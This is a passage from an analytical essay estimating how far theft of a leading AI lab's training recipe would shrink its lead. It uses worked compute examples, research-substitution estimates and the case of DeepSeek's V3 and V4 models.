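lead = (C_L ÷ C_R) × (m_L ÷ m_R)

A rival that steals the leader's recipe brings the recipe ratio down to 1 but leaves the compute ratio unchanged. In the earlier example, the leader has training runs of 100 units and a multiplier of 4, and one rival has runs of 20 units and a multiplier of 1. The leader's effective compute is 400 and the rival's is 20, so the lead is 20-fold. With the stolen recipe, the rival's effective compute rises to 80 and the lead falls to fivefold, which is the ratio of their training runs.

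To turn a lead into time, the analyst needs G, the field's yearly growth in effective compute:

months = 12 × ln(lead) ÷ ln(G)

With the 15-fold annual growth assumed earlier, the theft cuts the rival's lag from about 13 months to about 7. These figures come from invented inputs. With 8.6-fold growth the lag would fall from 17 months to 9, and with 50-fold growth it would fall from 9 to 5. The theft removes 46% of the lag in every case, because that is the recipe's share of the lead on a logarithmic scale. An analyst can therefore estimate the fraction of the lag a theft would remove, even if unsure of the growth rate.

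To catch up, the rival would need a recipe five times better than the leader's. It could in principle achieve this by adding its own methods to the stolen ones. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute catalogued 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and found that five came from DeepSeek itself, though he warns that developers tend to cite their own work. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, so the leader can use them too. Only methods the rival kept secret would offset the leader's extra chips.

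### How a better recipe helps small and large actors

Pilz and colleagues describe training in two steps. The number of operations a developer can buy with a given amount of money depends on the price of hardware, and the performance those operations produce depends on the algorithms. On a graph of performance against money spent, any improvement in hardware or algorithms shifts the whole curve.

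Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which let many more people afford it (the access effect). Someone spending $1,000 in 2021 could also train a much better classifier than in 2017 (the performance effect), and someone with $1 million could do better still. The same improvement therefore lets small actors reach a level that only large ones had reached before, and lets large actors reach a level that no one had.

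The table applies one fourfold improvement in a recipe to the earlier example. Each figure is the effective compute of the best model an actor can train.

| | Leader (runs of 100) | Rival (runs of 20) | Small state (runs of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the old recipe | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| The leader finds a better one | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| The rival steals it | 400 | 80 | 1 |
| Someone publishes it | 400 | 80 | 4 |

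Suppose a useful ability appears at an effective compute of 60. Reaching it takes 60 units of compute with the old recipe and 15 with the new one, so the rival gets the ability once it trains a model with the stolen recipe. The leader already had the ability, and by the time of the theft its best model is at 400, where it may have abilities that the rival can't reach at 80.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that every actor's budget stays the same, then drop the assumption because the largest developers have raised their spending much faster than anyone else. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. The ratio of the largest developers' compute to their rivals' can therefore grow even as recipes spread.

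### When the remaining lead matters less

A fivefold lead in compute is worth little on a task that has reached its performance ceiling. Pilz and colleagues mention, as examples, recognising handwritten digits and voice-controlled devices that only have to recognise a fixed list of commands.

CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek's model scored 96% to 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%, so both were near the maximum. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The competition scores alone would suggest that GPT-5.5's lead had almost gone.

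Diminishing returns have a similar but gentler effect. If scores rise with compute as in the regression by Mertens and colleagues, on a test where the leader scores 50%, the rival in the example would score about 26% before the theft and 37% after. On an easier test where the leader scores 95%, the rival would score 87% before and 92% after. The leader's advantage in compute is the same on both tests, but few customers would pay much for the last three points.

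Some abilities, mostly dangerous ones, matter once a rival reaches a fixed level. If a model at 400 can help someone make a weapon, the leader in the example has about 13 months to prepare before the rival reaches that level without theft, or about seven months with it. Pilz and colleagues argue that protection against such dangers depends on how well society uses the time between the leader's discovery and everyone else's. They think a leader could use its better models and more numerous copies for defence, for example to find software flaws before weaker models do. They warn that in biology, attackers may have such an advantage that a better model doesn't help the defender much.

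Even a small lead may also bring most of the gains where two sides compete directly, as in financial trading. The leader may keep its customers even after losing its performance advantage, because people who have built their work around one company's products are slow to switch. The value of the remaining fivefold lead depends on the use, so an analyst should estimate it separately for hacking, commerce and weapons.

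### One theft and standing access

A single theft gives the rival the recipe as it stood that day. After that, the gap between the two sides' recipes depends on how fast each finds new methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model of innovation in which a lab's progress depends on how much research it does and on the methods it already knows. The paper assumes that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while the labs' staff and research compute also roughly tripled. Steady progress has thus required ever more research, as it has in industries from farming to semiconductors.

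On those figures, a lab that does a quarter as much research as the leader ends up with about a quarter of the leader's multiplier. That would account for the fourfold recipe gap in the example, and the theft leaves that difference in research in place. In the simplest version of the model, the theft doesn't change how much the rival's research adds to its multiplier each year. The rival would go from 1 to 3 in the first year without the theft, so it goes from 4 to 6 with it, while the leader goes from 4 to 12.

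| Years after the theft | Leader's multiplier | Rival's, with the theft | Recipe ratio | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 36 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 108 | 30 | 3.6 | 18 |

On a logarithmic scale, the rival has lost half its gain after one year and nearly all of it after three. The gap reopens more slowly if the stolen methods also help the rival find new ones. If research effort and existing knowledge contribute equally to progress, the lead is 8 after one year and 14 after three. Nobody has measured which version better describes a thief.

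The table also uses a fixed compute ratio of 5. Epoch AI found that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If the leader's stock grew at that rate and the rival's didn't grow, the ratio would go from 5 to 20 in twenty months, which would restore all of the original lead even if nobody found another new method.

A rival with standing access, perhaps through a spy on the staff or a lasting foothold in the network, sees each new method soon after the leader finds it. If it gets everything three months late and the leader's recipe improves threefold a year, the recipe ratio stays at about 1.3 and the total lead at 6.6, or about eight months. A rival that stole the newest recipe only once would be worse off than this after about four months.

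Standing access might also reduce the compute ratio by letting the rival skip experiments. At MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs took between an eighth and a quarter of research and development compute. If a similar rival spent a fifth on final runs, and standing access let it move half of its other research compute into them, its final runs could take three-fifths, three times as much as before. The leader's total lead would fall from a factor of 6.6 to about 2.2, or three and a half months. In these calculations, this is the closest a stolen recipe comes to cancelling a lead in compute, but it probably overstates the rival's gain. A 90-day run on every chip a lab owns uses only a quarter of a year's compute, so one run could triple in size only if the lab had previously divided its final-run compute among several models.

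Some evidence also suggests that labs can't easily give up experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their research compute on them, even though they can learn a good deal from what the leaders publish and release. Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. As far as anyone knows, MiniMax and Z.ai didn't have the leaders' secret methods, so a rival with a well-placed spy might save more. But a rival that had stopped doing its own research would have little to fall back on if the leader found the spy.

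### Compute for experiments

Whether the gap reopens depends a good deal on whether a rival with fewer chips can still find new methods. Barnett's study gives the best evidence that it can. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used by Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, added up the compute used by the experiments in the paper that introduced it. He counted total operations separately from the size of the machine, because some methods need a large cluster for a short time. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across many chips, needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s but hardly any operations.

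Researchers limited to eight H100s, or to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, could have made half of the 36 innovations. The experiments behind the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a machine with eight chips. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

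He also found that the compute needed for a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the quarter of innovations that needed almost no operations. If that continues, the median method in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations. This is one unit in the example, which is a twentieth of the rival's largest run but the most the small state can manage. A rival like China could therefore still run many such experiments, while a small state could run about one.

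The study counts only published experiments. It leaves out failed ideas and most later checks that a method still helps in a big model, so it understates the compute that research takes. It also leaves out post-training, where experiments may need less compute, and the closed labs, which often work at the largest scales. Labs seem to think they need far more compute than the study suggests. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, even though GPT-5 had a smaller final training run than its predecessor. A rival could match the size of that run, use the same recipe, and still fall behind over the following year because it had less compute for experiments.

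Limits on chips might also change how researchers work. Barnett expects that people with few chips would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that need less compute. His figures measure the compute researchers used when chips were fairly plentiful, which may be more than the methods required.

#### Whether researchers can replace chips

A rival short of chips could hire more researchers instead. Whether this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. The inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, and at 0 neither is of any use without a matching amount of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute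 became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the labs' response shows how willing they were to swap one for the other.

Estimates of how easily researchers and compute can replace each other depend on how research compute is measured. When it was measured in plain operations, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that they replaced each other easily. When it was measured as the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models, which took more compute as the models grew, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that researchers and compute can't replace each other at all.

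The difference matters a great deal to a thief. Suppose the rival has a fifth of the leader's research compute and the same number of researchers, and that compute and researchers count equally. The equal weighting is an assumption, and the paper's main result doesn't depend on it. With an elasticity of 2.58, the rival does 54% as much effective research as the leader, and could match the leader by having 2.2 times as many researchers. With an elasticity of 0, it does a fifth as much however many people it hires.

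Even the pessimistic result may not be so bad for the rival. If its largest models and its research compute are both a fifth of the leader's, the two can each run the same number of experiments near the size of their own largest models. The rival is at a disadvantage mainly with methods whose value shows only at the leader's scale, and it can't use those yet.

Whitfill and Wu advise caution about both results because they had only 27 yearly observations from four companies. They also assumed that research compute was always a third as large as training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that research compute was about nine times as large as the compute used for final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't change the elasticity if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Cunningham and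 colleagues suggest an easy test, in which labs ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

#### AI systems as researchers

If AI systems do much of the research, the supply of researchers depends on chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would become self-sustaining, with better models finding better recipes that make still better models, even if the labs added no people or chips. By their figures, research productivity would have to rise 15% for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

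They compare this with the record since February 2025. The leading Claude model gained 16 points over that period, and Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. That is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, and the researchers think the fourfold figure is probably too high. So the feedback doesn't yet sustain itself, although they expect the effect of each point to grow. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

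Stronger feedback from AI to AI research would probably make a single theft less valuable. The leader would have better models than the rival and run more copies of them, so it would find new methods faster and the recipe gap would reopen sooner. This would be clearest if experiments were the bottleneck, because the rival would then be short of chips both for running AI researchers and for testing their ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI replacing human researchers but explicitly omits such bottlenecks, so it can't settle the point. Cunningham and colleagues count compute bottlenecks among the best evidence against an acceleration.

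An appendix also covers an extreme case of scale dependence, in which a better recipe does nothing until the lab has enough training compute to use it. A rival whose recipe is already as good as its compute can support would gain nothing from stealing a better one until it bought more chips.

### DeepSeek from V3 to V4

People who think good methods can overcome a shortage of chips usually mention DeepSeek, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do. The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 covers only the chip-hours of its final run, priced at $2 each, and excludes experiments, staff and the purchase of chips. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at MiniMax and Z.ai, the company spent roughly $25 million to $46 million on research and development compute, including that run. That would still be far less than its American competitors spent.

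DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in the spring of 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per active weight per token, its pretraining took about 10²⁵ operations, which 4,300 H100s could do in 90 days. That is about three times as many as V3's pretraining took and close to the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The figure doesn't include reinforcement learning or experiments.

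The smaller model, V4-Flash, shows the access effect within one company. By the same calculation, its pretraining took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than V3's. Yet in DeepSeek's internal tests, its base model beat the base model of V3.2, an updated V3, on most benchmarks. V4-Pro shows the performance effect, because DeepSeek used its newer methods in a larger training run and got its best model so far.

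Some of the new methods reduce the compute needed to run the model. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 and a tenth as much memory to store the tokens it has already processed. Barnett expected researchers short of chips to do this kind of work.

Estimates of how close this brought DeepSeek to the frontier differ. The company says that V4-Pro's reasoning trails the best models by about three to six months. CAISI reads the tests that DeepSeek chose to report as suggesting a lag of only two months. CAISI chose its own tests in advance, including some that no developer had seen, and found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. The odds that GPT-5.5, then the newest American model, would solve a given task were about 12 times those for V4-Pro. At 15-fold growth a year, an eight-month lag corresponds to a sixfold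 gap in effective compute, and a two-month lag to a 1.6-fold gap.

CAISI's figure seems the most reliable, because DeepSeek had an interest in choosing tests on which its model did well. CAISI has an interest too, since its parent agency, NIST, describes its work as part of an effort to secure American leadership in AI. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly.

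CAISI also finds that the best American models have tended to lead the best Chinese ones by about eight months. If that is right, better methods have kept Chinese labs from falling further behind but haven't closed the gap. Even holding the gap steady may have been difficult. The compute used in DeepSeek's pretraining runs grew about 2.4-fold a year between V3 and V4, while training compute across the field has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010. If the leading labs' runs grew as fast as the field's, DeepSeek fell further behind in compute and made up for it with better methods, distillation or both.

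Nobody can say how much came from each. American agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled American models. V4's post-training also uses a different kind of distillation that copies nobody else's work, in which DeepSeek trains specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trains one model to imitate them all. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek stole a recipe, so its record is only indirect evidence of what a theft would do.

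### Leapfrogging a shortage and reaching the frontier

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen insights can let an adversary overcome its resource constraints. But Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute, and that developers without it will probably fall behind at the frontier. They found that compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance at the start of their data and 88% at the end.

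The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different goals. A rival that wants a particular ability can use a stolen recipe to make up for a shortage of compute. In the four-step table above, the rival reaches the useful ability with 20 units of compute instead of the 60 that the old recipe would have required, which makes up for a threefold shortage. A rival that wants the best model in the world can't make up for its shortage with the leader's own recipe, because the leader uses that recipe too and has more compute.

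DeepSeek's results fit this division. V4-Pro was well behind GPT-5.5, but CAISI found it cheaper to run on five of seven tests than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of about the same ability.

RAND's claim is strongest for a state that wants a known ability, has enough chips for a moderate-sized training run and can't download a model that already has that ability. It is weaker for a commercial competitor, because customers compare its model with the best one on sale that month. For a state that wants to lead the field, the claim holds only if the state can keep its source inside the leading lab for years and also build up its own compute.
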